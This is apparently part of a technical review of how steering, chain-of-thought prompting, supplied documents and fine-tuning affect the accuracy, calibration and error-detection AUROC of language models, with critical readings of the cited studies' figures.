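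However, the ITI figures are strangely regular. On RACE, ITI raised DeepSeek 7B's ECE from 4.40% to 16.56%, a factor of 3.76, exactly the same as for Mistral. On MMLU, ITI's accuracy is 96.2% of the unsteered accuracy for all three models that Miao and colleagues tested. Separate experiments on different models would almost never give identical ratios, so these figures cannot count as independent measurements and are a poor basis for conclusions about ITI.

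Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering*, obtained somewhat better results. With ITI, the accuracy of Llama 3.2 1B rose from 50.94% to 54.46% on CommonsenseQA and from 34.19% to 35.56% on school mathematics, but the accuracy of Qwen2.5 3B on CommonsenseQA did not change. ITI also performed weakly in Sun's controlled study.

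One possible reason is that ITI steers only a few heads. Miao and colleagues trained a probe on each of the 960 attention heads in DeepSeek 7B to predict how far the model's probabilities were from the truth. No single head explained more than 8.5% of the variation, and the best 48 heads together held less than a sixth of the total signal.

Neither team reports an AUROC for the steered model, so ITI's effect on the ranking of answers is unknown. The argument that a constant shift in activations cannot separate right answers from wrong ones is based only on how the method works.

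### Steering up the gradient of a confidence score

Liu and colleagues designed USteer to avoid steering with a fixed vector. It changes the activations to raise a score that researchers built to detect errors.

The output stage of a language model holds a vector w_v for every token v. The logit of the token is w_v · z, where z is the model's normalised activation. USteer applies this output stage to an earlier layer and finds the token ĉ with the highest logit there. The score is

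g(z) = (w_ĉ · z)² / |z|²

It is high when the activation points in nearly the same direction as the vector of the favoured token. At each step of writing, and in each of the last few layers before the final one, USteer computes how g would change with the layer's activation x and moves x a fixed distance in the direction that raises g fastest:

x ← x + α · ∇g / |∇g|

The gradient of g with respect to z is proportional to

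w_ĉ − [(w_ĉ · z) / |z|²] · z

This is the part of w_ĉ perpendicular to z. Ignoring the normalisation, each step therefore turns the activation toward the token the layer already favours. The method needs no marked answers and adds almost no time (12.8 milliseconds per token instead of 12.5 on the 1B model).

The steering direction now varies from question to question, but it still doesn't depend on whether the favoured token is right. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that steering "may reinforce an existing error" when the model is confidently wrong. Accuracy can still improve, presumably because an earlier layer sometimes favours a better token than the one the model would otherwise write, and because changing one token can change the reasoning that follows.

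The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after USteer. StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer, and GSM8K and AQuA are mathematics tests.

| | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 50.94 → 54.05 | 77.72 → 79.20 | 84.44 → 85.26 | 86.49 → 86.90 |
| StrategyQA | 58.52 → 63.32 | 68.56 → 70.74 | 72.49 → 75.55 | 78.60 → 79.04 |
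| GSM8K | 34.19 → 36.24 | 79.91 → 80.97 | 91.51 → 91.74 | 94.54 → 95.00 |
| AQuA | 37.80 → 39.37 | 54.72 → 55.12 | 75.20 → 77.17 | 77.17 → 77.17 |

Most of these gains are too small to distinguish from chance individually. For the two smaller models, the 95% margins of error are about 2 to 3 points on the larger tests and 6 on StrategyQA and AQuA, and Liu and colleagues do not claim statistical significance. But 15 of the 16 comparisons favour USteer and the other is a tie, which is hard to explain by luck alone, even though the steering strength was tuned separately for most of the tests.

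Almost two thirds of USteer's accuracy gain on Llama 3.2 1B came from the quarter of questions where the unsteered model had been least confident. Accuracy rose by 6.7 points in that quarter and by 2.6 points over all the questions. This selection effect would tend to lower AUROC even if the confidence signal missed no additional errors.

USteer also made Llama 3.2 1B more confident. When the model sampled its answers at a temperature of 1, USteer raised the average probability of the tokens it wrote from 0.675 to 0.719. Agreement between samples, the basis of semantic entropy, also increased, with the average number of different answers over five attempts at each question falling from 2.37 to 2.20. Liu and colleagues do not report how much of this increase in confidence was on wrong answers.

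Liu and colleagues report how well g ranks the answers of unsteered models. At the final layer, its AUROC ranges from 0.503 for the 1B model to 0.765 for Qwen2.5 3B, both on AQuA. The paper and its appendices include no such measurement after steering, for g or any other confidence score, so they don't show whether g still detects errors. USteer users cannot assume that those AUROCs still hold, because the method by design raises g on every answer, right or wrong. Training that rewards a model's own confidence raises the same concern.

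USteer's largest gain, 4.8 points, was on StrategyQA with the 1B model, where g's unsteered AUROC for detecting errors was 0.523, barely better than chance. The gain amounts to 11 of 229 questions, so it may be partly luck. If it is real, USteer's benefit does not depend on g being a good error signal, which is puzzling because the method's rationale is that g is one.

As with DoLa, the engineer could instead measure confidence with the unmodified model, in this case by running the finished answer through it once. The selection effect would remain. Nobody appears to have tried this with USteer.

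### Pushing stated confidence down

If a fixed vector can make a model overconfident, subtracting one should make it less so. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Wired for Overconfidence*, using models that first answered a question and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99. They took wrong answers given with high confidence, replaced each with the right answer, and recorded how the activations changed just before the model stated its confidence. In ten components of the model, they averaged this change over the cases where the replacement made confidence fall sharply. They then subtracted the resulting vector while the model rated its answer to each question.

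Calibration improved greatly on PopQA, a set of factual questions, where ECE fell from 0.570 to 0.020 for Llama 3.2 3B and from 0.492 to 0.111 for Qwen2.5 3B. The improvements on MMLU were smaller, from 0.171 to 0.074 for Llama and from 0.281 to 0.188 for Qwen.

A control experiment suggests that the vector doesn't detect errors. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the model's wrong answer with a different but plausible wrong answer, its preference for high confidence fell by 7.71 logits, almost as much as the 8.50 it fell when they inserted the right answer. They conclude that these components respond to the answer the model has committed to, largely regardless of whether it is correct.

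The paper does not report AUROC, but its other figures suggest how discrimination changed. For Llama on PopQA, increasing the steering strength from 0.5 to 0.6 lowered ECE from 0.063 to 0.020 but worsened the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161. Accuracy did not change, because steering began only after the model had written its answers. Since the Brier score worsened despite better calibration and unchanged accuracy, discrimination almost certainly declined, which means that the setting with the best ECE did not have the most informative confidence.

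An engineer can also get most of the benefit without changing the model. Platt scaling uses answers already marked right or wrong to fit an S-shaped curve that converts stated confidence into a probability of being right. As long as the curve rises, it preserves the ranking of answers by confidence. On the same Llama and PopQA combination, it reached an ECE of 0.008, and it beat the best steering result in all four comparisons that Zhao and colleagues report. They present their work as an explanation of where overconfidence arises rather than as a better calibrator, which is the more convincing case for it.

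### Setting the push separately for each answer

Steering can make a model's confidence more informative only if it pushes activations differently for right and wrong answers, which requires some evidence about which answers are right. Several methods get this evidence from a probe trained on answers labeled right or wrong.

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) shows why a separate probe helps. In Qwen2.5 7B, Miao and Ungar found one direction that predicts how often the model answers a question correctly and another that predicts the confidence it states. The two are almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 at every layer. Moving the activations along the second direction changes the model's stated confidence without bringing it closer to the accuracy that the first direction predicts. Adding a constant vector could move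 Mistral 7B's average stated confidence on mathematics problems from 64.7% down to 23.1% or up to 99.0%.

Miao and Ungar therefore use the first direction to decide how strongly to steer along the second. A probe estimates the model's chance of answering the question correctly, and a curve fitted beforehand converts that estimate into the steering strength that should make the model state a matching confidence. On mathematics problems, ECE fell from 14.9% to 3.7% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 35.1% to 3.3% for Mistral 7B and from 36.0% to 10.7% for Qwen2.5 7B. The model solved each problem and stated its confidence in separate runs. When it did both in the same text, stronger steering of the stated confidence reduced accuracy.

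CORAL uses a probe to correct the answer as well as the confidence. It applies to multiple-choice questions, where the model gives each option j a probability p_j. The probe reads the activations for each option and predicts the gap between that probability and the truth:

r_j = 1 − p_j if option j is right, and r_j = −p_j if it is wrong

CORAL adjusts the predictions r̂_j to sum to zero and adds them to the original probabilities. It then sets any negative results to zero and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. CORAL can also multiply the correction by a strength factor, but a factor of 1 worked best.

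Suppose a model gives three options probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. If the probe predicts gaps of −0.30, +0.35 and −0.05, the probabilities become 0.40, 0.55 and 0.05, and the answer changes to the second option. On another question with the same original probabilities, the probe might predict +0.15, −0.10 and −0.05, which raises confidence in the first option to 0.85. Recalibrating the original probabilities alone could not treat the two questions differently, because those probabilities are identical. Miao and colleagues call CORAL a steering method, but it reads the activations without changing them, so the original probabilities remain available, as they do with DoLa.

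Miao and colleagues report that CORAL raised accuracy by 10% on average and halved ECE. The improvements were similar on four tests that the probe had not seen in training, so the probe had learned more than the quirks of particular datasets. This is good evidence that steering can raise accuracy without worsening calibration.

CORAL is weaker evidence about discrimination because there is no AUROC. Mistral's results on RACE allow a rough check, since ECE was about 3% both before and after. A model that gives every answer a confidence equal to its accuracy a has a Brier score of a(1 − a). CORAL raised accuracy from 61.43% to 74.93%, which would lower that score by 0.049. The reported Brier score fell by 0.041, from 0.197 to 0.156. If those scores refer to the chosen answer, as their size suggests, the higher accuracy accounts for the whole improvement, and the confidence became no better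 at separating right answers from wrong ones. The selection effect could explain this.

The clearest measurement of discrimination comes from a method that leaves the answer alone. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence*, had Qwen3 4B solve mathematics problems and then write "yes" or "no" to indicate whether it was confident. It wrote "yes" 97.5% of the time, so the word told a user almost nothing. Their method, probe-conditioned head intervention, uses a probe in a middle layer to estimate the probability s that a confident answer is wrong. If s is below 0.5, nothing happens. Otherwise, the output z of each attention head in the next four layers becomes

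z′ = (1 + (g_h − 1) · s) · z

where g_h is a number learned for each head. Training chooses these numbers so that "yes" becomes less likely after wrong answers and stays likely after right ones.

| Qwen3 4B | ECE (%) | AUROC | Wrong answers changed from "yes" to "no" (%) | Right answers changed from "yes" to "no" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 21.9 | 0.665 | – | – |
| Fixed vector | 21.9 | 0.667 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
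| Probe-conditioned, at the last token before "yes" or "no" | 11.7 | 0.903 | 82.2 | 10.8 |
| Probe-conditioned, at the five tokens before that | 9.2 | 0.911 | 63.3 | 5.1 |

The answers are the same in every row, so the selection effect cannot have influenced the AUROC, and the rise from 0.665 to about 0.9 is a real improvement in the error signal. On Gemma 3 4B the method helped less, raising AUROC from 0.768 to 0.817. The fixed vector in this comparison had almost no effect, so the experiment shows only that this vector could not match the method's improvement, not that fixed vectors do harm.

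A steering method's effect on the error signal depends mainly on whether the push is based on evidence about the particular answer's correctness. Whether the push goes up or down, or whether the vector stays constant, matters much less. USteer computes a new direction at every token, but the only evidence it uses is the model's existing preference, so it cannot treat a confident error differently from a confident right answer.

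Using a probe is not enough if it separates right and wrong answers poorly. When Li and colleagues applied their method only at a token where the probe separated them less well, AUROC fell to 0.382, worse than chance. An engineer with a good probe could more simply use its estimate as the confidence score and leave the activations alone. None of these three studies compares steering with that option in its main results, so they do not show that steering improves the ranking beyond what the probe already provides.

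## Asking the model to reason step by step or giving it documents

Engineers can also add text to the model's context before it answers, without changing the model or its decoding. They can ask it to reason step by step (chain-of-thought prompting) or give it documents that may contain the answer. The answer's probability then depends on the added text as well as the question, so a mistake in that text can make the model confident in a wrong answer.

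Step-by-step reasoning raises accuracy far more reliably than layer contrast or steering. In Sun's controlled study, it raised Llama 3 8B Instruct from 61.1% to 73.0% on TruthfulQA, from 75.6% to 81.2% on TriviaQA, and from 36.6% to 56.0% on HaluEval, which tests whether models make up facts. Qwen2.5 7B gained 16.0 points on TriviaQA and 29.5 on HaluEval but lost 0.6 on TruthfulQA, within the study's noise. Longer answers do not explain the gains. When Sun prompted Llama to think briefly and answer in one or two sentences, it scored 75.0% on TruthfulQA with answers less than half their usual length. Sun measured only accuracy, so evidence about confidence has to come from other studies.

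### What the answer's probability means after reasoning

When a model answers question x directly, the token probability of answer a is P(a | x). After the model writes reasoning r, the token probability becomes P(a | x, r), the probability of the answer given that reasoning. If the reasoning ends with "so it must be B", B is almost certain to come next, whether or not the reasoning is sound.

The chance that the model reaches answer a when it reasons is an average over everything it might have written:

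P(model reaches a | x) = Σ_r P(r | x) · P(a | x, r)

Suppose a model's reasoning leads to answer B in 60% of runs and to C in the other 40%, and each run gives its own answer a probability of 0.99. A single run then shows a confidence of 0.99 whichever answer it reaches, which doesn't reflect the 60/40 split. An engineer can estimate the split by running the model several times and counting how often it gives each answer.

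*CALIBER* (2026) trains models to state their confidence before and after reasoning. The first figure estimates how likely the model is to solve the problem, and the second estimates how likely the answer it reached is to be right. The second should be the better guide, because the reasoning is extra evidence. Token probability doesn't use that evidence well, because it measures how well the answer follows from the reasoning, not whether the reasoning is correct.

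The best test of this explanation comes from models that answer questions about images. In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) took 3,900 questions on which Qwen3-VL 8B mentioned its final answer in its reasoning. They masked every mention and recomputed the probability of the same answer. They scored the confidence by the prediction–rejection ratio, which is 100 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one.

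| Confidence from sequence probability | Prediction–rejection ratio |
|---|---|
| No reasoning | 49.8 |
| With reasoning | 14.1 |
| With reasoning, random words masked | 21.0 |
| With reasoning, mentions of the answer masked | 47.5 |

The answers are identical in the last three rows, so the selection effect cannot explain the recovery. Confidence became less informative mostly because the model had already written its answer in the reasoning.

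Welch and colleagues also found that confidence rose with the number of times the reasoning mentioned the answer, even among wrong answers. This helps explain why confidence ranks answers less well after reasoning. Reasoning pushes most probabilities close to 1, and the small differences that remain partly reflect how often the model repeated the answer.

### Higher accuracy, lower AUROC

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in text-only models using three multiple-choice tests: ARC-Challenge (1,172 science questions), CommonsenseQA (1,221 questions) and MMLU (14,042 questions). The model chose an option immediately in one condition and, in the other, wrote up to 512 tokens of reasoning before being asked for its choice. In both conditions, they used the probabilities of the options, rescaled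 to sum to 1, as the model's confidence.

The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained on a larger model's reasoning.

| | Accuracy (%) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, ARC-Challenge | 90.50 → 97.67 | 0.860 → 0.774 |
| Llama, CommonsenseQA | 90.16 → 94.96 | 0.798 → 0.747 |
| Llama, MMLU | 80.79 → 91.57 | 0.800 → 0.761 |
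| Distilled model, ARC-Challenge | 67.41 → 87.94 | 0.782 → 0.702 |
| Distilled model, CommonsenseQA | 59.26 → 72.38 | 0.731 → 0.683 |
| Distilled model, MMLU | 54.62 → 77.36 | 0.718 → 0.642 |

Accuracy rose and AUROC fell in all six comparisons. The distilled model's large accuracy gains partly reflect an unfair baseline, since it had been trained to reason before answering.

Llama's accuracies look too high. Meta measured 73.0% for this model on MMLU with step-by-step reasoning. No whole number of right answers out of 1,172 gives 90.50% or 97.67%, so Cheng and colleagues may have left some questions out. The direction of the changes is therefore more reliable than their size.

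### How much of the fall is the selection effect

Llama's largest fall in AUROC, 0.086 on ARC-Challenge, is also the least certain. Its errors there dropped from about 111 to about 27, and an AUROC computed from 27 errors has a margin of error of at least 0.07, so the fall could be partly due to chance. On MMLU, the distilled model still made about 3,200 errors after reasoning, down from about 6,400, so chance cannot explain its fall in AUROC.

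The selection effect could explain the fall in AUROC. Before reasoning, the distilled model's AUROC of 0.718 on MMLU meant that a wrong answer had lower confidence than 71.8% of the right ones on average. Suppose reasoning corrected the half of the errors for which this share averaged 79% and left the half for which it averaged 64%. AUROC would then fall to about 0.64, as it did, even if the remaining errors kept exactly the same confidence. This calculation ignores how the corrected answers change the group of right answers, and any right answers that became wrong. A gap of that size between easy and hard errors is plausible, so the AUROC figures alone do not show that the confidence signal got worse.

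Cheng and colleagues plotted the distilled model's confidence in its wrong answers on ARC-Challenge. These answers tended to have lower probabilities than its answers overall when the model didn't reason first, but about the same probabilities when it did.

The entropy figures support the same conclusion. On MMLU, the distilled model's average entropy fell from 80.74 before reasoning to 10.56 after it, on the paper's scale. Even if every right answer after reasoning had zero entropy, the wrong ones could average at most 47. So the average wrong answer after reasoning was much more confident than the average answer before it.

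Selection might still produce part of this pattern. Ruling it out requires comparing the same questions in both conditions. Welch and colleagues did this with their image models, sorting questions by whether the answer was right without reasoning and with it. On questions that a model got wrong both times, its token probabilities still rose more often than they fell, which correcting other errors cannot cause.

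In their control test, naming the breed of a pet in a photograph, reasoning lowered Qwen3-VL 8B's accuracy from 79.3% to 76.2%, so it did not remove easy errors overall. The ratio by sequence probability still fell from 71.0 to 23.1. Reasoning therefore does weaken token probability as an error signal, but Cheng and colleagues' results do not show how much of the falls they reported came from this and how much from selection.

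### Which signals hold up

Cheng and colleagues also ran a much larger experiment on written answers. It covered four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, three styles of step-by-step prompt, three sets of factual questions and a news summarisation task. They tested eight detectors and marked the answers in two ways, by matching text and by comparing meaning. AUROC fell in 440 of the 768 settings they count. Their tables give these totals for each detector:

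| Detector | What it uses | Settings in which AUROC fell |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The model's rating of its answer | 42 of 54 |
| SelfCheckGPT-Prompt | The model's comparison of its answer with other samples | 68 of 96 |
| Sharpness | Token probabilities adjusted by activations | 68 of 96 |
| Perplexity | Token probabilities | 64 of 96 |
| SelfCheckGPT-NLI | Contradictions between samples | 56 of 96 |
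| Hidden score | Activations | 53 of 96 |
| EigenScore | How far samples differ in meaning | 48 of 96 |
| Attention score | Attention between tokens | 41 of 96 |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that detectors based on agreement among samples are more robust than those based on internal states or self-evaluation. Their results support the comparison with self-evaluation well. EigenScore got worse in exactly half of its settings, about what we would expect if reasoning had no consistent effect on it, while stated confidence got worse in more than three quarters. The evidence for the comparison with internal states is weaker, because the hidden score and the attention score did about as well as the agreement methods. However, the attention score was often close to chance even without reasoning, so it could not get much worse.

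One example shows why self-evaluation gets worse. A model named the wrong film as Walter Matthau's first. When asked to reason, it added that its answer was based on reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia, and its stated confidence rose from 0.2 to 1.0. Repeated sampling still occasionally produced the right film, in 3 of 15 answers for one detector and 1 of 20 for the other, so the samples still showed some uncertainty.

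The overall count of 440 is weaker evidence than it looks. Excluding stated confidence, AUROC fell in 66% of settings when the researchers marked answers by matching text, but in only 53% when they compared meaning. The two methods can give very different results. On HaluEval, reasoning raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 30% to 37% by one method and from 40% to 77% by the other. Because the marking is this uncertain, a small change in AUROC may reflect the marking more than the detector.

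Welch and colleagues found a clearer difference between token probability and agreement. To measure agreement, they ran each model ten times per question and counted how many answers matched the most common one. These are the results for Qwen3-VL 8B, first without reasoning and then with it.

| | Accuracy (%) | Ratio by sequence probability | Ratio by agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds | 79.3 → 76.2 | 71.0 → 23.1 | 52.5 → 26.4 |
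| OK-VQA (general knowledge) | 55.9 → 52.1 | 52.5 → 24.1 | 43.6 → 47.8 |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 38.1 → 46.0 | 45.0 → 12.3 | 10.7 → 43.4 |
| MathVista (visual mathematics) | 63.6 → 70.4 | 43.2 → 21.9 | 34.5 → 68.4 |

Reasoning lowered the ratio in all 16 combinations of the four models and these four tests when confidence was measured by sequence probability. When confidence was measured by agreement, reasoning raised the ratio in 12 of the 16, and all four exceptions were on pet breeds. This pattern is expected from the formula for averaging over lines of reasoning, because agreement estimates that average and a single token probability does not.

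Using agreement instead, however, requires ten full runs, each with its own reasoning. For Qwen3-VL 8B, the best signal with reasoning was better than the best signal without it only on MathVista. It was slightly worse on OK-VQA and MMMU-Pro and far worse on pet breeds.

Undetected errors can also fall when confidence ranks answers less well, if accuracy rises enough. With sequence probability as the confidence signal, Welch and colleagues' average of undetected errors over all levels of coverage fell from 0.143 to 0.126 on MathVista. The average rose from 0.167 to 0.208 on OK-VQA, where both accuracy and the ranking got worse.

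The evidence on stated confidence is mixed, and some of it contradicts Cheng and colleagues. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) compares models trained to reason with similar models that answer directly. On factual questions, the reasoning models had better calibration and AUROC throughout. GLM-Z1, one of the reasoning models, was 7 points less accurate than its counterpart on one test, but its AUROC was 0.078 higher. On mathematics, GLM-Z1 had a lower AUROC than its counterpart.

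*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) reports that reasoning models are generally overconfident and become more so as they reason for longer, especially where the extra reasoning does not improve accuracy. Reasoning may help a model judge its answer up to a point, after which it mainly makes the model more confident.

A large gain in accuracy does not have to lower AUROC, which measures how well a model's confidence separates correct answers from errors. In *Thinking Out Loud* (2025), fine-tuning on worked reasoning raised a 32B model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 9.67% to 65.7% and its AUROC from 0.695 to 0.810. In other cases, the paper found that errors became harder to separate from correct answers, and it suggests selection as a possible reason.

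Newer methods are designed to score the whole line of reasoning instead of the final answer. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) compares two models' next-token distributions along the reasoning, counts the tokens at which the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them exceeds a set threshold, and converts that count into a confidence score. Because the score is based on differences between the models, one model's high confidence in its own conclusion need not inflate it.

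### Supplied documents

Giving the model a document d changes the answer's probability from P(a | x) to P(a | x, d), in the same way as reasoning does. But the document comes from outside the model, usually from a search system, and may be wrong or irrelevant.

In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) tested three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on factual questions. Each model answered every question 15 times without a passage, 15 times with a correct passage and 15 times with a misleading one. GPT-4.1 mini produced the misleading passages by rewriting correct ones with plausible false content.

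Correct passages raised both accuracy and confidence. Misleading passages made the models answer many questions wrong on most of their attempts. Zhou and colleagues then looked at questions that a model had mostly answered correctly until it saw the misleading passage. On these questions, the uncertainty scores bunched more tightly at low values in all three models, even though uncertainty should have risen because the passage contradicted what the model had learned in training.

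Their uncertainty score comes from the K highest logits, a₁ to a_K:

uncertainty = K / Σ_k (a_k + 1)

The score falls as the logits grow, even if they all grow by the same amount, which would leave the token probabilities unchanged. A low score is therefore only indirect evidence about token probability. In one example, though, the probability clearly rose as well. Asked who was president of the United States, Qwen2.5 7B began its answer with "Joe", whose logit was 4.75 above the next. When it was given text stating that an "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 election, it began with that name instead, and the gap grew to 13.24.

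Agreement among samples is unlikely to reveal a false claim in a supplied document. Repeated runs average over different lines of reasoning, but every run uses the same document, so they will tend to repeat it.

A probe might do better. Zhou and colleagues trained several, and on TruthfulQA the best one for Qwen2.5 7B had an AUROC of 0.794, against 0.591 for average token log-probability. The difference was smaller on TriviaQA (0.812 against 0.774). But these tests appear to use questions without supplied passages, so they do not show that a probe can catch errors caused by a misleading document.

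Even accurate documents can do harm by making a model less likely to decline to answer. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call a document sufficient if it contains enough information for a definite answer to the question. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro to sort documents by this definition, and its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples.

With documents, the rate of declining to answer fell from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o, and from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. These models date from 2024, and it is odd that Gemini declined every question without documents. Some of this fall is desirable, because a model should answer when the documents contain the answer. But when the documents didn't contain enough information, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of declining. On Musique, a set of questions that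 require combining several facts, 55.4% of the documents were insufficient in this way.

The leading models correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions for which the document was insufficient, because they already knew the answer, could fill in a missing step or guessed well. A system that declined all such questions would lose these correct answers. Joren and colleagues instead fitted a simple model that predicts errors from the language model's rating of its own answer and the label for whether the document is sufficient. The system then declines when the predicted risk of error is too high.

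This raised accuracy among the answered questions by 2 to 10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma, compared with using self-rated confidence alone. On HotpotQA, another test that requires several facts, Gemma 27B gained more than 10% at the strictest thresholds. It gained nothing on Musique, where it was right only 18.4% of the time and the fitted model gave the sufficiency label no weight.

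## Fine-tuning for factual accuracy

Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, so it also changes the ordinary probabilities that an engineer could still use after a change in decoding. To make a model more truthful, engineers can train it on correct answers, train it to prefer the more factual of two texts, or train it to admit when it doesn't know.

The evidence does not support a general claim that fine-tuning for truthfulness makes a model's confidence less informative. Training on correct answers often leaves a model overconfident, but in the broadest direct test, most confidence scores ranked answers better after training. The claim is largely untested for training on factual preferences, because there seems to be no clean before-and-after measurement.

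### Why training on correct answers can sharpen probabilities

In supervised fine-tuning, the model sees questions with their correct answers, and training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which for a single answer is

loss = −log p(correct answer)

When a model already gives the right answer a probability of 0.90, its accuracy on that question cannot improve. Training still raises the probability, because going from 0.90 to 0.99 cuts the loss from 0.105 to 0.010. If the model's confidence also rises on questions it gets wrong, it becomes overconfident.

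Training with cross-entropy loss does not necessarily make a model overconfident. If an answer were right 70% of the time, the model would minimise its average loss by giving that answer a probability of 0.7. But each training question usually comes with one fixed answer, which a large model can memorise. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) reports that training on single outputs drawn at random from known distributions brought the probabilities of 12 models closer to the intended ones, even for distributions absent from the training data. Training on single answers is therefore not enough to cause overconfidence.

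Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, sorted science questions by whether Llama 3 8B could already answer them, then fine-tuned the model on equally large sets with different mixtures of known and unknown questions. Calibration got worse as the share of known questions rose. With only known questions, accuracy levelled off after about 200 training steps while confidence kept rising, until it averaged more than 85% for both right and wrong answers. With only unknown questions, accuracy and confidence rose together. After 600 steps, AUROC was 0.85 for the model trained on unknown questions and 0.77 for the model trained on known ones.

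Removing questions the model already knows from the training data does not reliably improve calibration. Removing a quarter of them improved it on one dataset and worsened it on another. Wang and colleagues instead kept all the questions and penalized high confidence only on those with low loss, a sign that the model already knew the answer. On five multiple-choice tests, ECE was between 9.5% and 20.5% after ordinary fine-tuning and between 2.0% and 8.9% with one version of their method, which kept accuracy the same or raised it slightly. Temperature scaling helped much less. On the science questions, for example, it lowered ECE only from 11.2% to 9.9%. These comparisons leave out the model before fine-tuning, so they show that fine-tuned models are overconfident but not that fine-tuning caused this.

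*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares six models with their instruction-tuned versions. Instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average but also raised expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 points, and the Brier score got worse despite the higher accuracy. Developers usually combine instruction tuning with training on human preferences, so this result cannot be attributed to training on correct answers alone.

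### Training on facts the model does not know

Training on unknown facts may help calibration, but it may also teach a model the general habit of stating things without a basis. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) investigated this risk in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, and *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarises the research that followed. Models hallucinate more as the share of new facts in the training data rises. They answer unfamiliar questions by imitating the answers given to unfamiliar questions in training. Newly learned answers also become more probable in unrelated contexts, which raises the probability of wrong answers.

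*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) traces part of the damage to interference between similar names. After a model learned that "Bergadena", an invented city, is in Greece, it began making mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Learning the same fact about "Loc_fcfb42", which doesn't resemble a city name, did not cause these mistakes. Keeping the model's outputs close to those it gave before training reduced the errors. So did freezing some of its parameters, in cases where the model didn't need to learn new facts.

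These findings are compatible with those of Wang and colleagues, who measured confidence on multiple-choice questions rather than how often a model invents facts in free text. Fine-tuning on new facts could cause more errors and still leave the model's confidence better matched to its accuracy. If so, removing unfamiliar facts from the fine-tuning data to make a model more truthful may also make it more overconfident.

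### A direct test of the error signal

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Small Updates, Big Doubts*, tested whether fine-tuning on correct answers makes errors harder to detect. They used instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 3B and Mistral 7B. The questions came from TriviaQA, NQ-Open (questions people typed into Google) and SQuAD, which supplies a passage containing the answer. GPT-5 mini graded the models' answers.

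All three of their training methods are forms of low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights W₀ frozen and learns a small correction to them:

W = W₀ + B · A

The basic method is LoRA, which adds a correction, BA, to the original weights, W₀. B and A are narrow matrices, here of rank 32, so they contain far fewer numbers than W₀. PiSSA starts B and A from the most important components of the original weights, and DoRA adjusts the direction and size of the weights separately. An engineer can remove the correction at any time and score an answer with the original model.

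Accuracy rose by 2.6 to 6.1 points on TriviaQA, 0.4 to 3.1 on NQ-Open and 0.1 to 1.6 on SQuAD. Hu and colleagues then measured the AUROC of seven detectors and also trained probes on the models' activations. Three of the detectors use agreement among sampled answers (semantic entropy, SelfCheckGPT and a measure of how closely the samples are connected), two use the answer's probability, with and without an adjustment for length, and two use entropy computed from token or sequence probabilities. The table gives AUROC before and after LoRA for four of these signals.

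| | Sequence probability | Semantic entropy | Mean token entropy | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, TriviaQA | 0.815 → 0.866 | 0.821 → 0.874 | 0.846 → 0.830 | 0.809 → 0.864 |
| Llama, NQ-Open | 0.698 → 0.762 | 0.703 → 0.745 | 0.730 → 0.723 | 0.753 → 0.722 |
| Llama, SQuAD | 0.697 → 0.735 | 0.716 → 0.803 | 0.638 → 0.701 | 0.710 → 0.769 |
| Qwen, TriviaQA | 0.813 → 0.897 | 0.832 → 0.869 | 0.832 → 0.815 | 0.856 → 0.865 |
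| Qwen, NQ-Open | 0.719 → 0.782 | 0.767 → 0.772 | 0.723 → 0.680 | 0.760 → 0.727 |
| Qwen, SQuAD | 0.668 → 0.744 | 0.667 → 0.753 | 0.656 → 0.741 | 0.736 → 0.741 |
| Mistral, TriviaQA | 0.757 → 0.869 | 0.787 → 0.879 | 0.740 → 0.782 | 0.867 → 0.868 |
| Mistral, NQ-Open | 0.679 → 0.789 | 0.705 → 0.768 | 0.668 → 0.706 | 0.775 → 0.728 |
| Mistral, SQuAD | 0.703 → 0.725 | 0.683 → 0.744 | 0.672 → 0.750 | 0.781 → 0.745 |

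The five detectors based on agreement or probability improved in all 135 combinations of detector, model, question set and training method, though sometimes only slightly. The two entropy detectors got worse in 19 of their 54 combinations. The selection effect cannot explain the improvements, because it lowers AUROC.

Part of the improvement probably comes from more uniform wording. Fine-tuning on short answers trains a model to phrase them in one way, so the probability of an answer depends less on its wording and length. This would explain why, for Llama and Qwen on the two question sets without passages, the AUROC of sequence probability rose by 6 to 8 points on average, while that of the connectedness measure, which compares meanings, rose by only about 1. Users benefit from the higher AUROC whatever its cause, but more uniform wording would not make the model better at identifying questions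 it is likely to get wrong.

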